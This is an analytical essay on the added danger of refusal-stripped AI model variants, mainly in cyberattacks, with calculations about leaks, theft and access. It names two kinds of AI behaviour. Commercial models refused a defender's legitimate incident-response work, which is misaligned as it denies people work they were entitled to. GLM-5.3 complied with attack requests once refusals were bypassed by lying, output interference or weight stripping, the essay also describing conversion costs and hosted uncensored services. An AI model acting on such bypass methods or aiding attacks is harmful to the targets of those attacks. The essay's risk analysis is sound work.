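On CyberGym, the test of finding known vulnerabilities, there was hardly any lag. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent, slightly above the 83.8 percent that *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* gives for Mythos 5, Anthropic's model from June. Long attacks were harder for it. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was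 Irregular's best result for an open model.

Added hazard is best measured by whatever is closest to what the attacker needs. A criminal with some hacking skill could finish a partial exploit by hand, so partial credit helps estimate that person's P. A novice can't do that and needs a model that completes the attack. An open model may therefore eliminate a leaked variant's added hazard for skilled attackers months before it does so for novices.

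### What a few months are worth

If a leaked variant initially adds r units of harm per month and an open model matches it after L months, it adds about r × L units in total, provided the alternatives barely improve before then. If they improve steadily, the total is about half that. With r at 100, a four-month lag gives 200 to 400 units and a seven-month lag gives 350 to 700.

The monthly harm is unlikely to be constant, because defenders use the time to fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Each one they fix reduces the harm a later attacker can do, so a leak in the first month would probably be worse than one in the fifth. But publishing a fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI reports that for six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3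 turned published fixes into working exploits before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on cybersecurity. In the formula's terms, they should work on H because they can't hold down P. But stronger defences take time to build, and holding down P for a few months provides some of that time. The argument is more persuasive against measures that would be costly to maintain and delay attackers by only a few weeks.

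There is little direct evidence of how much harm occurs during these months. The Donweb article reports that Nathan Lambert, writing in the Interconnects newsletter on 6 October, found no serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its weights were released. This counts somewhat against predictions of immediate and obvious damage, but it is weak evidence of safety. Victims often don't know which tools an attacker used, and a month is a short time for an attack to be planned, carried out and traced.

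The lag estimates also apply only to hacking, and AISI warns against extending its figures to other abilities. In biology, a lag of months might help defenders less, since developing a vaccine usually takes longer than fixing a browser.

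## Who holds the weights

How much a variant adds to what a person can do depends on the access that person already has. A customer of a closed model can only send it requests, so a refusal-stripped variant might greatly expand what they can do. The same variant might make almost no difference to a thief who has copied the weights, because the thief can already run the model without filters and alter it.

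For a single person, the change in P, the chance of having a dangerous ability, is:

added chance = r × (s − u)

Here r is the chance that the person can get the variant, s is the chance of succeeding with it, and u is the chance of succeeding by the best route without it. Security and vetting affect r, and safeguards on the original model affect u.

### What a closed service withholds

When Anthropic tested GLM-5.3's safeguards, it also considered whether the same methods would work on its own Claude models. GLM-5.3 refuses a direct request to attack a critical system. According to Vonk, Anthropic used a simulated world to try three kinds of pressure to get past this refusal, 50 times each.

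| Kind of pressure | What the user has to control | GLM-5.3 complied | Claude, through Anthropic's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false account of the situation | The prompt | 64% | Refused |
| Interference with the model's output | The software that runs the model | 92% | The service doesn't allow it |
| Removal of refusals | The weights | 100% | Users can't get the weights |

Fasano and colleagues report that the attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Of the three attacks, only the false account tests how GLM-5.3 and Claude respond to the same pressure. The other two fail against Claude because Anthropic runs the model and keeps the weights. The comparison doesn't show that Claude's refusals would survive if someone stole the weights, and they probably wouldn't, since Anthropic makes helpful-only versions of its models.

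The table also suggests how much a stripped copy adds for someone who already has GLM-5.3. The gain is close to 100 points over a plain request, which the original refuses, but only 36 points for a user who tells a convincing lie and 8 points for one who can interfere with the output. The 8-point gain is 50 successes instead of 46, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures measure only willingness in one simulated setting, not how often the attack would have worked.

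Members of the public can influence a closed model only through prompts, so u depends on how well the service resists jailbreaks. Anthropic reports that outsiders who were offered rewards for breaking Fable 5's filters spent over 1,000 hours trying and found no universal jailbreak (a technique that works on a wide range of requests). In another outside test, the model did not comply with any single-message request for help with planning a cyberattack, developing exploits or evading defences, even when testers added one of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent them all, and aims to make them so slow and costly that it can catch users before they do much harm. This evidence comes from the company selling the model, and it suggests that u is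 low for the public but above zero.

A successful jailbreak temporarily gives a member of the public some of what a variant would. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks has four measures, one of which is how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. Its example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else could would have rated as serious, but one that gets a model to find it today rates zero because every scanner detects it. The model behaves the same way in both cases, but u has risen.

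### A closed model in numbers

Suppose a closed model can build a kind of exploit that no public model can, and its developer makes a refusal-stripped variant. The figures below are invented.

| Holder | Chance without the variant (u) | Chance with it (s) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the public using the filtered service | 3% | 60% | 57 points |
| Vetted customer with filters lifted but refusals intact | 35% | 60% | 25 points |
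| Thief with the original's weights who can't convert them | 45% | 60% | 15 points |
| Thief with the original's weights who can convert them | 58% | 60% | 2 points |

With the original model, an unskilled thief has a better chance than a vetted customer of getting harmful output, because nobody monitors a private copy. The thief can try as often as the hardware allows and can interfere with the model's output without changing its weights.

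The gain matters only if the person can get the variant. If the developer keeps it on a secure internal system, r is about zero for the public and the 57-point gain does not occur. If the developer offers it to everyone and 10,000 people would misuse it, about 5,700 more of them succeed. If only vetted customers can use it and five of them would misuse it, about one more of them succeeds on average.

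A leak could easily do more harm than misuse by vetted customers. A 1 percent chance that the variant's weights end up on a public website adds 57 expected successes, assuming all 10,000 people could run the model. But the original's weights could leak too, and someone would then probably remove the model's refusals and post the result. The added risk from the variant is therefore only the increase in the chance that a refusal-free copy gets out.

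### Models for vetted customers

Anthropic and OpenAI offer vetted customers less restricted models, some with different weights and some with only fewer filters. The companies' announcements mostly make clear which are which, but the product names don't.

Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 as "the same underlying model" as Claude Fable 5, with cyber safeguards lifted. It also planned a biology programme that would remove the biology and chemistry filters for selected researchers but keep the cyber ones. One set of weights can therefore serve the public, security teams and biologists, with different safeguards for each.

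OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a programme in which the filters around GPT-5.5 block verified defenders less often. A smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI trained mainly to be more permissive and did not intend to be much more capable. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote a demonstration exploit for a published vulnerability but declined to run it against a live server, while GPT-5.5-Cyber ran it. By late June OpenAI had made GPT-5.5-Cyber both more permissive and more capable, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

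In August OpenAI reorganised this access into two tiers, described in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue removes the cyber filters around the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol trained to refuse less and perform better at some specialised tasks.

| Model or programme | Compared with | Weights | What changes |
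|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Fable 5 | Same | Cyber filters |
| Anthropic's planned biology access | Claude Fable 5 | Same | Biology and chemistry filters |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | GPT-5.5 | Apparently the same | Fewer blocks by cyber filters |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, as first offered | GPT-5.5 | Different | Refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | Same | Cyber filters |
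| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6 Sol | Different | Refusals and some skills |

OpenAI measured how often each model completed requests for advanced hacking work, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of these requests with all its safeguards and 2.0 percent through Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3 percent, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 percent.

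Lifting the filters alone made almost no difference here because the refusals in the weights block the same requests, so the test doesn't measure what the filters would catch on their own. OpenAI built the test to show how much less GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses, and says the filters do get in the way of ordinary defensive work. But for the requests in the test, a Daybreak Blue customer is hardly better off than a member of the public, so a variant adds nearly as much for that customer as for the public.

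In Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking, by contrast, the filters kept Fable 5 from making any progress, while Mythos 5, which has the same weights, did very well. The model itself may seldom refuse tasks like the ones Anthropic used. How much a refusal-stripped variant adds for a vetted customer therefore depends on which requests the filters were blocking and which the model would refuse even without them.

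GPT-5.6-Cyber seems to add mainly a greater willingness to comply. It did better than Sol at turning known vulnerabilities into exploits and at judging the severity of new ones. It did worse on a test that included writing up findings, apparently because its reports were sometimes too short. On ExploitBench, Sol did better within the standard limit of 300 steps, and the gap narrowed at 600. OpenAI concluded that the new model, like Sol, is below its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

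Giving the model to vetted customers can, on average, prevent more harm than it causes, because most of them use it to fix things. OpenAI itself used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could have combined, and Google has fixed the more serious one. OpenAI also used the model to find over 400 vulnerabilities in the core of a popular operating system that could give an attacker extra privileges.

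Vetting can still fail, and an outsider can steal an honest customer's account. An account thief can't alter any weights, so a variant available through the account adds about as much to what the thief can do as it would for a member of the public. Since September OpenAI has required every individual account in Daybreak to use a hardware security key, a physical device that makes a stolen password much less useful. OpenAI also monitors use, so the thief's access may not last long, whereas someone who steals the weights faces neither the key requirement nor the monitoring.

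### Evaluators and employees

An outside evaluator needs a model that doesn't refuse, for the same reason a developer does. Vonk notes that both Anthropic and the US government's CAISI compared GLM-5.3 with American models whose safeguards were off. Much like vetted customers, these evaluators can misuse a model they can query, but they can't copy the weights unless the developer hands them over. There are also few of them, and a good evaluation can prevent harm by revealing a danger before release.

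An evaluator can make a fine-tuned or refusal-stripped variant of an open-weight model without the developer's help, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3. Anthropic's edited copy added almost nothing to the public danger, since altered versions were online within days of the model's release.

Employees of the developer have very different levels of access. Many only need to use a model, which they can do through an internal service that doesn't let them copy the weights. A report on securing model weights by the US research organisation RAND (2024) finds that most uses don't require free access to the full file. A dishonest employee restricted to an internal service gains a lot if it also offers a helpful-only version, because they couldn't make one themselves. A researcher who can read and retrain the original gains little from that version except time and secrecy. Stripping the model's refusals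 would use company hardware and might attract attention, while asking an existing variant a few questions might look like ordinary testing.

Some employees can also leave with the training method. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a person can pass on some technical insights in a brief conversation, whereas weights exist as a file. This matters most for capability-trained variants, because a rival with a similar original model could use a leaked method to make its own variant even if nobody stole the developer's version.

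### Stealing the variant or the original

RAND's report on model weights, which draws on interviews with 32 experts, sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and abilities. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says they range from opportunistic criminals looking for money to nation-states with large budgets. The report identifies 38 ways to gain access to the weights. It also cites at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently.

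These classes describe how well an attacker can break in. How much danger a variant adds depends on a separate skill, whether the attacker can convert the original model. A leading intelligence agency could probably do both. A criminal gang might get the weights by bribing an employee but have no one who has ever trained a model. It could still hire someone to convert the model or sell the weights to a buyer who can.

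RAND argues that a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture to use stolen weights without restrictions. It estimated the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief might work out the architecture, the arrangement of the model's layers, from the weights. RAND's argument leaves out the model's refusals, which come with the stolen file. This omission probably matters little for a thief who knows how to get around refusals, since GLM-5.3 complied in 92 percent of runs without any change to its weights. It matters more for a thief who only knows how to type in a request.

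The thief's extra chance of getting a refusal-free model can be calculated. Let q be the chance of stealing the original's weights, and c the chance that the thief can then strip them before the ability loses its value. Suppose the developer keeps the original and the variant together, so that one break-in yields both. Without the variant, the thief ends up with a refusal-free model with probability q × c. With it, the probability is q. The difference is:

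added chance = q × (1 − c)

If q is 2 percent and c is 90 percent, the variant adds 0.2 percentage points. If c is only 10 percent because the thief has little skill or time, it adds 1.8 points.

Now suppose the developer keeps the variant on a separate system where the chance of theft is q_v. If the two thefts are independent:

added chance = q_v × (1 − q × c)

With q_v at 6 percent and the same skilled thief, the variant adds 5.9 points, almost 30 times what it added when both files were equally secure. In this example, weak storage matters more than the thief's lack of skill.

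A variant could well be less secure than the original. The developer can put the weights it uses for customers behind interfaces that allow queries but not copying, but researchers who make a variant need fuller access because they have to change the weights. *Security*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, says that AI companies still sometimes keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although the speaker expects this to become less common. If test variants are among those copies, they are easier to steal than the weights in the data centre. Nobody has published how companies store their helpful-only versions, so q_v is a guess.

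Anthropic's method of serving vetted customers has an advantage here. Because Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share their weights, offering Mythos 5 creates no additional file for a thief to steal. GPT-5.6-Cyber is a separate set of weights, so OpenAI has one more model to protect. (Anthropic still has to protect the helpful-only versions it makes for testing.)

A capability-trained variant is also more worth stealing than a stripped one because the thief is less likely to be able to reproduce it, which means c is lower in the formula. However, a thief who took GPT-5.6-Cyber instead of Sol would get a model that is much more willing but, on OpenAI's tests, only somewhat better at hacking, and no better on some tasks.

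### People who download an open model

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody has to steal them, so RAND sees no value in securing particular copies. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can do whatever a thief could do with stolen weights.

Hardware is still a constraint, although Vonk points out that people can rent machines large enough for GLM-5.3. The original and the stripped copy need the same machines, so the hardware cost is the same for both.

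Z.ai nevertheless tried to control who could use GLM-5.3 for sensitive work. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters in August 2026, describe plans to screen risky requests, monitor the model's work and reserve its most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Z.ai could enforce these measures on its own service, but not on downloaded copies. An unverified Z.ai customer may therefore face tighter restrictions than someone who downloads the same model.

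A refusal-stripped copy of an open model adds little for a skilled downloader, but more for someone who wouldn't know how to get round the refusals. Even a small gain per person can add up if many people download the copy. How much a release adds also depends on how the model was changed. OpenAI made versions of gpt-oss that it didn't release. Publishing the one with only its refusals removed would mostly have saved people some work, while the biology version would have given them the results of reinforcement learning that very few outsiders could have done in 2025.

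The latency argument's third premise is nearly right about refusal removal on an open model by people able to do it themselves, but it is wrong about the public's access to a closed model. GLM-5.3 has not erased that difference, because the best closed models remained ahead of it. Baptista and Chen report that, by Z.ai's own figures, Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent on ExploitBench to GLM-5.3's 54.4, and completed 247 attack-development tasks in six hours to GLM-5.3's 130. A refusal-stripped copy of Mythos 5 would have given the public capabilities in August that no downloadable model offered.

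### When refusals hinder defenders

Refusals also hinder people defending against attacks. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company ran into this problem in July 2026 while investigating an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent. Its staff wanted an AI model to analyse the logs, which meant submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. They first tried commercial models, which blocked the requests. The company complained that the providers' guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). It then switched to a copy of GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which helped it work out what had happened.

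*Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts how Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused security requests from the writer's team, including one to scan the software OpenWorker for flaws. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have found that the leading models often refuse their requests.

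Anthropic accepts that its filters block some harmless work. It lists log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart to study it as benign uses that the filters aren't meant to stop, but they block requests that don't look clearly safe. Anthropic says it made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It also intends to block Fable 5 from developing exploits and testing networks by breaking into them, which are part of a security professional's normal work, until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.

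The argument against refusals is strongest where attackers have alternatives. A criminal who meets a refusal can lie, try a jailbreak or use an altered open model. A defender who obeys the provider's rules and an employer's policies may have fewer options. Refusals could then hinder defenders more than attackers, in which case a variant without them would reduce expected harm. Willison suspects that the restrictions on American models put defenders at this disadvantage, since Chinese open-weight models either lack them or can be retrained to remove them.

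The Hugging Face case supports only part of this argument. The attackers were OpenAI's own models, which broke in during an internal test that the company ran with reduced cyber refusals, rather than a criminal using a freely available stripped model. Hugging Face needed a model without a provider's filters for its analysis, and it used an unaltered one, GLM-5.2, whose built-in refusals evidently didn't prevent the work. That fits CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 helps with technical steps when nobody states a malicious purpose. The case is therefore good evidence for better filters and for access to capable open-weight originals, but weaker evidence that defenders need stripped copies.

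Some defensive work does require a variant. OpenAI's completion rates show that lifting filters would hardly help a team authorised to develop exploits, because GPT-5.6 Sol would still refuse. Such a team can do its work with GPT-5.6-Cyber through a monitored service, so OpenAI does not have to release the weights to the public.

That solution's weakness is that a company has to approve each defender. A team can't easily apply in the middle of an attack, and many small teams may never apply. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it argued that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools without depending on a few closed-model providers. A public variant would be available to all of them immediately, but also to every attacker who couldn't have made one.

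## The skill, money and time that conversion takes

How much danger a posted refusal-stripped copy adds depends on the skill, data, computing and time needed to convert the original, and on how many would-be attackers can't or won't do the conversion themselves. This holds even for open models, where the latency argument is strongest. Anyone may download GLM-5.3 and alter it, but some would-be attackers may lack the skill or resources to do so.

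### The price of removing refusals

Anthropic used about 2,200 hours of chip time to remove GLM-5.3's refusals, and Vonk puts the cost at roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimates that a team that had done this before would need about 600 hours, or about $1,200.

Earlier conversions of smaller models were much cheaper. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that they had undone Meta's safety training on a single chip with a budget of under $200. Their altered model refused about 1 percent of requests on two tests of harmful instructions. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) needed 45 minutes and less than $2.50 to convert Llama 3 70B. Llama 3 8B took five minutes and less than 50 cents, or half an hour on a free Google service.

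GLM-5.3 has about 743 billion parameters, according to Spheron, a company that rents out AI chips. That is about ten times the size of the larger Llama models.

| Original | Year | Billions of parameters | Computing cost | Cost per billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 2023 | 70 | under $200 | under $2.90 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 70 | under $2.50 | under $0.04 |
| GLM-5.3, Anthropic's conversion | 2026 | 743 | about $4,400 | about $5.90 |
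| GLM-5.3, experienced team (estimate) | 2026 | 743 | about $1,200 | about $1.60 |

According to Volkov, the chip time needed to remove a model's safety training fell from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. Volkov expected it to fall by another factor of two to ten in 2025. The GLM-5.3 figures look like a sharp reversal, since even an experienced team would pay about 45 times as much per billion parameters as Volkov did.

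Much of the difference may come from what each figure includes. Volkov priced one successful run, in the third study of a series on the same problem, while Anthropic's total seems to include trial and error. GLM-5.3 is also too big to fit on one chip, which complicates any work on it. The figures show that a price measured on a small model can be far too low for a large one, but given these differences, they don't show that refusals have become harder to remove.

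Even so, $4,400 is within reach of a small business, a criminal gang or a determined hobbyist.

### Skill, data and time

The price of computing doesn't cover the knowledge and materials a person needs to start. Volkov trained on two private datasets, one of about 18,000 low-quality questions and answers and the other of about 5,000 better ones. Anyone repeating the work would have to write or find similar data, but this is a small obstacle, since FAR.AI used only 51 examples and refusal ablation needs no harmful answers.

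The skill required is harder to estimate. Anthropic employs some of the world's most experienced AI engineers, yet it used nearly four times the computing it thinks a practised team would need. But outsiders have produced versions that look comparable. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a stripped GLM-5.3 whose pseudonymous uploader claims it refuses 7.5 percent of harmful requests. That is within the 2 to 12 percent range Anthropic measured for its own copy, although the two tests probably used different requests. Public software also automates much of the procedure, so users don't have to understand how the procedure works.

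A low refusal rate doesn't prove that a variant gives useful answers. Volkov points out that the usual measure counts any attempt to reply as a success, so a model that answered every request with gibberish would get a perfect score. Anthropic and FAR.AI also tested their variants' abilities, but a variant uploaded by a stranger may not have been tested this way. Someone without technical knowledge, choosing among thousands of files, could easily pick a bad one.

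The delay before a variant appears has also shrunk, from 20 days for a high-quality stripped version of Llama 3 70B in 2024 to only days for GLM-5.3.

### What it costs to run a variant

A person who has a variant still needs hardware to run it. GLM-5.3's standard file takes up about 743 gigabytes, and Spheron recommends eight top-end data-centre chips for it. Anthropic's figures imply a price of about $2 per chip per hour, so eight chips would cost about $16 an hour, or nearly $11,700 for a month of continuous use. Volunteers have compressed the model to about half its size, so it fits on four of these chips, though compression can make a model less capable.

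The original needs the same machines, so downloading a finished variant saves its user only the cost of making one. As a share of the total:

share saved = M ÷ (M + R × t)

If making the variant costs $1,200 and running it costs $16 an hour, someone who wants ten hours of use saves 88 percent of the total by downloading a finished copy, while someone who wants 500 hours saves 13 percent. The cost of conversion might make a curious amateur give up, but a gang that plans to run the model for weeks would hardly notice it.

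Smaller models are cheaper to run. Z.ai also publishes GLM-5.3-Flash, and *we have a year to fix security everywhere* (jyn, 2026) estimates that a person could run it at home on $5,000 to $15,000 of hardware. A group that specialises in such conversions posted a refusal-stripped version within about a week of Flash's release. In one of Anthropic's sessions, Flash turned a known Chrome bug into a working chain of exploits with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing. Vonk reports that the run would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. The lowest estimate for converting the full GLM-5.3 is about 58 times that amount.

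### Ready-made copies

Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026, according to Stokel-Walker. They were altered copies of models other than GLM-5.3, most of them weaker, because Z.ai didn't release GLM-5.3's weights until late August. Many may also be repackaged versions of the same few variants. A model that doesn't refuse is therefore easy to find, but the total is little help in judging how dangerous the best of them is.

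Copies of GLM-5.3 have since joined them, and some are advertised as useful for attacks. One maker claims to have tested a copy by having it write working ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types. Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October the company took down a GLM-5.3 variant whose name described it as being for offensive hacking. The uploader continued to offer another stripped GLM-5.3, without that description in its name, to users who accept certain conditions.

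The policy depends on what a model is designed for, but the added hazard depends on what the model does and who has it. If those two GLM-5.3 files behave alike, removing one mostly changed how the uploader advertises. A plain name might still put off a few people who would search for a hacking model but wouldn't know what "abliterated" means.

Small file sizes make takedowns harder to enforce. Volkov found that the whole change to a Llama 3 model could fit in an add-on of under 100 megabytes, which anyone can attach to their own copy of the original. A platform trying to stop people from sharing variants would have to find these add-ons too, and people can easily send them to each other directly.

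Customers can also rent a variant without downloading anything. A start-up called Abliteration launched a refusal-stripped GLM-5.3 as an online service on 31 August 2026, within days of the weights' release, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (商傳媒, 2026). The service costs $20 a month (Mills, *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*, 2026). The company says it removed the model's refusals but kept its reasoning and programming abilities. The service still blocks some material, including sexual content about children and text about self-harm.

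With a hosted variant, the customer doesn't have to convert the model or supply the hardware. A year's subscription costs $240, which would pay for 15 hours on eight rented chips. For someone with no technical skill, a hosted variant makes a bigger difference than a free download. But it also puts a company between the user and the model again, and that company could monitor requests and close accounts. *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, the start-up's website, offers customers tools for setting rules and keeping audit records. It lists security testers, content-moderation teams and defence contractors among the intended users. It also advertises "zero retention by default", which would leave the company with few records to examine if a customer attacked someone.

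商傳媒 quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who objected to the launch, saying US companies were selling dangerous capabilities without any oversight. No US federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models, and the government's voluntary scheme for pre-release safety checks doesn't cover open models.

### Does posting a copy matter?

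Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, thinks free distribution of stripped models creates obvious risks. He told Stokel-Walker that Hugging Face's collection is "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that is very different from offering stripped models to everybody.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a public tool for removing refusals, calls safety training "censorship". He argues that the procedure merely "turns a model into an answering machine" and that people who use a stripped model needn't have bad intentions. He is surely right about most users, but his defence of the tool's purpose is compatible with Woodward's worry about the minority who would misuse it.

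Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 work with colleagues gave these tools their scientific basis, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn".

Some of this disagreement comes down to numbers. Suppose someone posts the first good refusal-stripped copy of a strong open model. The number of extra people who succeed in a serious attack because of it is the sum, over groups of potential attackers, of:

extra successes = N × (b − a) × s

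N is the number of people in the group who would try. The share who could get an equally willing model without the posted copy is a, and the share who could get one with it is b. The chance that such a model is enough for them to succeed is s. These figures are invented:

| Group | N | a | b | s | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 200 | 95% | 99% | 50% | 4 |
| Unskilled | 50,000 | 2% | 20% | 0.1% | 9 |

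The claim that anyone could make the variant is nearly right for the skilled group, where 95 people would succeed without the posted copy and 99 with it. But the claim is badly wrong for the unskilled group, where the copy raises the number of successes from one to ten.

Whether those nine matter more than the four depends on how much harm each person does. If a skilled attacker does 20 times as much harm as an unskilled one, the skilled group still accounts for most of the added hazard. The two groups would add equal hazard if s for the unskilled were about 0.9 percent instead of 0.1. That chance was presumably tiny when models could only explain how attacks work, because the reader still had to carry them out. It should be higher now that a small model can build an exploit with 20 minutes of human attention, although the person in Anthropic's test was a professional.

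The estimate that 2 percent of unskilled people would succeed with the original model may be too low, because they can lie to it. In Anthropic's simulations, a false story got past GLM-5.3's refusals 64 percent of the time. If 15 percent of the 50 unskilled people would succeed that way, and 20 percent would succeed with the posted copy, the copy adds only 2.5 successes. A cheap hosted service would increase the number of extra successes, because many unskilled people can't run a 743-gigabyte file themselves. If a subscription raised the share who succeed with the copy from 20 to 50 percent, and the share for the original were still 2 percent, the copy would add 24 successes.

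All of this applies to the first good copy. Once it is online, a has risen almost to b, and another copy of the same original adds almost nothing. The fiftieth person to post a stripped GLM-5.3 therefore makes little difference. Hugging Face does make a considerable difference by hosting all fifty, unless users would find the copies elsewhere. Each time a developer releases a stronger open model, the calculation has to be redone for its first stripped copy.

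### Looking for real attacks

If stripped open models were adding a great deal of danger, we should eventually see some damage from them. Nathan Lambert observed in early October 2026 that nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to GLM-5.3. In the same argument, he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April. He thought attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden change in the level of risk.

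In the following weeks, software makers disclosed several critical vulnerabilities, including flaws in the programming language PHP and the software platform GitLab, and people began to talk about "Black October". On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier argument but was nervous about it. Lambert conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period in which the whole industry has to change how it handles software.

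Black October is poor evidence about variants in either direction. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026), security researchers had reported the PHP flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, so the episode began with defenders using closed models. More disclosures can mean that software is becoming safer, if users install the fixes in time. Lambert also mentions a suspected theft of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, but cautions that the industry had large thefts long before these models existed.

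Stokel-Walker wrote in November that the dangers of stripped models "aren't hypothetical", citing Anthropic's laboratory tests as evidence. Fasano and colleagues rely on the same tests when they judge that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do. The tests show that the capability exists and is available, but not that anyone has used it to cause serious harm.

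How much the absence of known cases should reassure anyone depends on how often such cases come to light. Suppose each serious attack has an independent chance d of being traced publicly to the model within the period. If there have been k attacks, then:

P(no attack traced) = (1 − d)^k

If each attack has a 10 percent chance (d) of leaving a public trace, the chance that none do is 59 percent for five attacks and 4 percent for 30. The absence of public traces would then be fairly good evidence against dozens of serious attacks, but almost no evidence against a handful. If d is 1 percent, even 30 attacks would usually leave no public trace.

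Models that people run privately probably have a low d. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* cites two cases in which Anthropic documented attackers using AI agents to break into networks. It could do so because the attackers were using its service. A criminal who runs GLM-5.3 on a rented machine leaves no such record with the developer, so public cases will tend to involve closed models even if attackers increasingly prefer open ones.

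Saxe thinks privately run models could help criminals more than any single exploit suggests, because most of the criminal economy isn't held back by one difficult task. An agent could change that economy by helping at every stage, from breaking into a network to staying hidden and spreading through it, while one person supervises several such agents. Lambert is more reassured, because attacks have many stages. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that steals files from any Firefox user who visits it, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit. The two views conflict only if models stay bad at the other stages. GLM-5.3 completed a few of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, which gives Saxe's view some support.

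Even a confirmed attack with GLM-5.3 wouldn't show how much danger the variants add. Investigators would also have to find out whether the attacker used a stripped copy and whether the original would have refused the same requests.

### Making refusals harder to remove

Developers could respond by making conversion harder. *Tamper-resistant* training aims to produce a model whose safeguards survive further training by someone who holds the weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) used one such method to preserve refusals and to restrict knowledge useful for weapons. It reported that this was the first method to withstand the range of attacks in its tests, and concluded that progress was possible.

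There has been little evidence since then that tamper-resistant training makes conversion expensive in practice. O'Brien and colleagues found that safeguards added after pretraining seldom survive much further training. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks to harden it, but Anthropic still removed its refusals for $4,400. That hardening may not have included tamper-resistant training, so this isn't a fair test of the method. Filtering the pretraining text has held up better, but it doesn't stop a model from providing information it did learn.

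A tamper-resistant model also has to withstand the most capable person who wants to convert it, because everyone else can copy the result. If 10,000 people download a variant that cost $4,400 to make, the conversion cost is 44 cents per person. If better training made an experienced team's work a hundred times as expensive, at $120,000, the cost would stop most hobbyists. But a company charging $20 a month would take in that much from 500 subscribers in a year, before running costs.

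Making conversion harder could still be useful if it caused delay. If a stripped copy appears four months after the original rather than four days, defenders have time to fix vulnerabilities with the original's help. And if nobody publishes the stripped copy, each new attacker has to do the whole conversion themselves. Tamper resistance therefore works best alongside rules that discourage people from sharing variants, and those rules do little while anyone can make a new variant in an afternoon.

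### The European Union's compute test

European law offers one possible rule, but its main test measures computing, which is the wrong thing to measure for this purpose. The EU's AI Act gives companies that provide general-purpose models certain legal duties, such as documenting the models. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies another company's model can take on a provider's duties too. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original.

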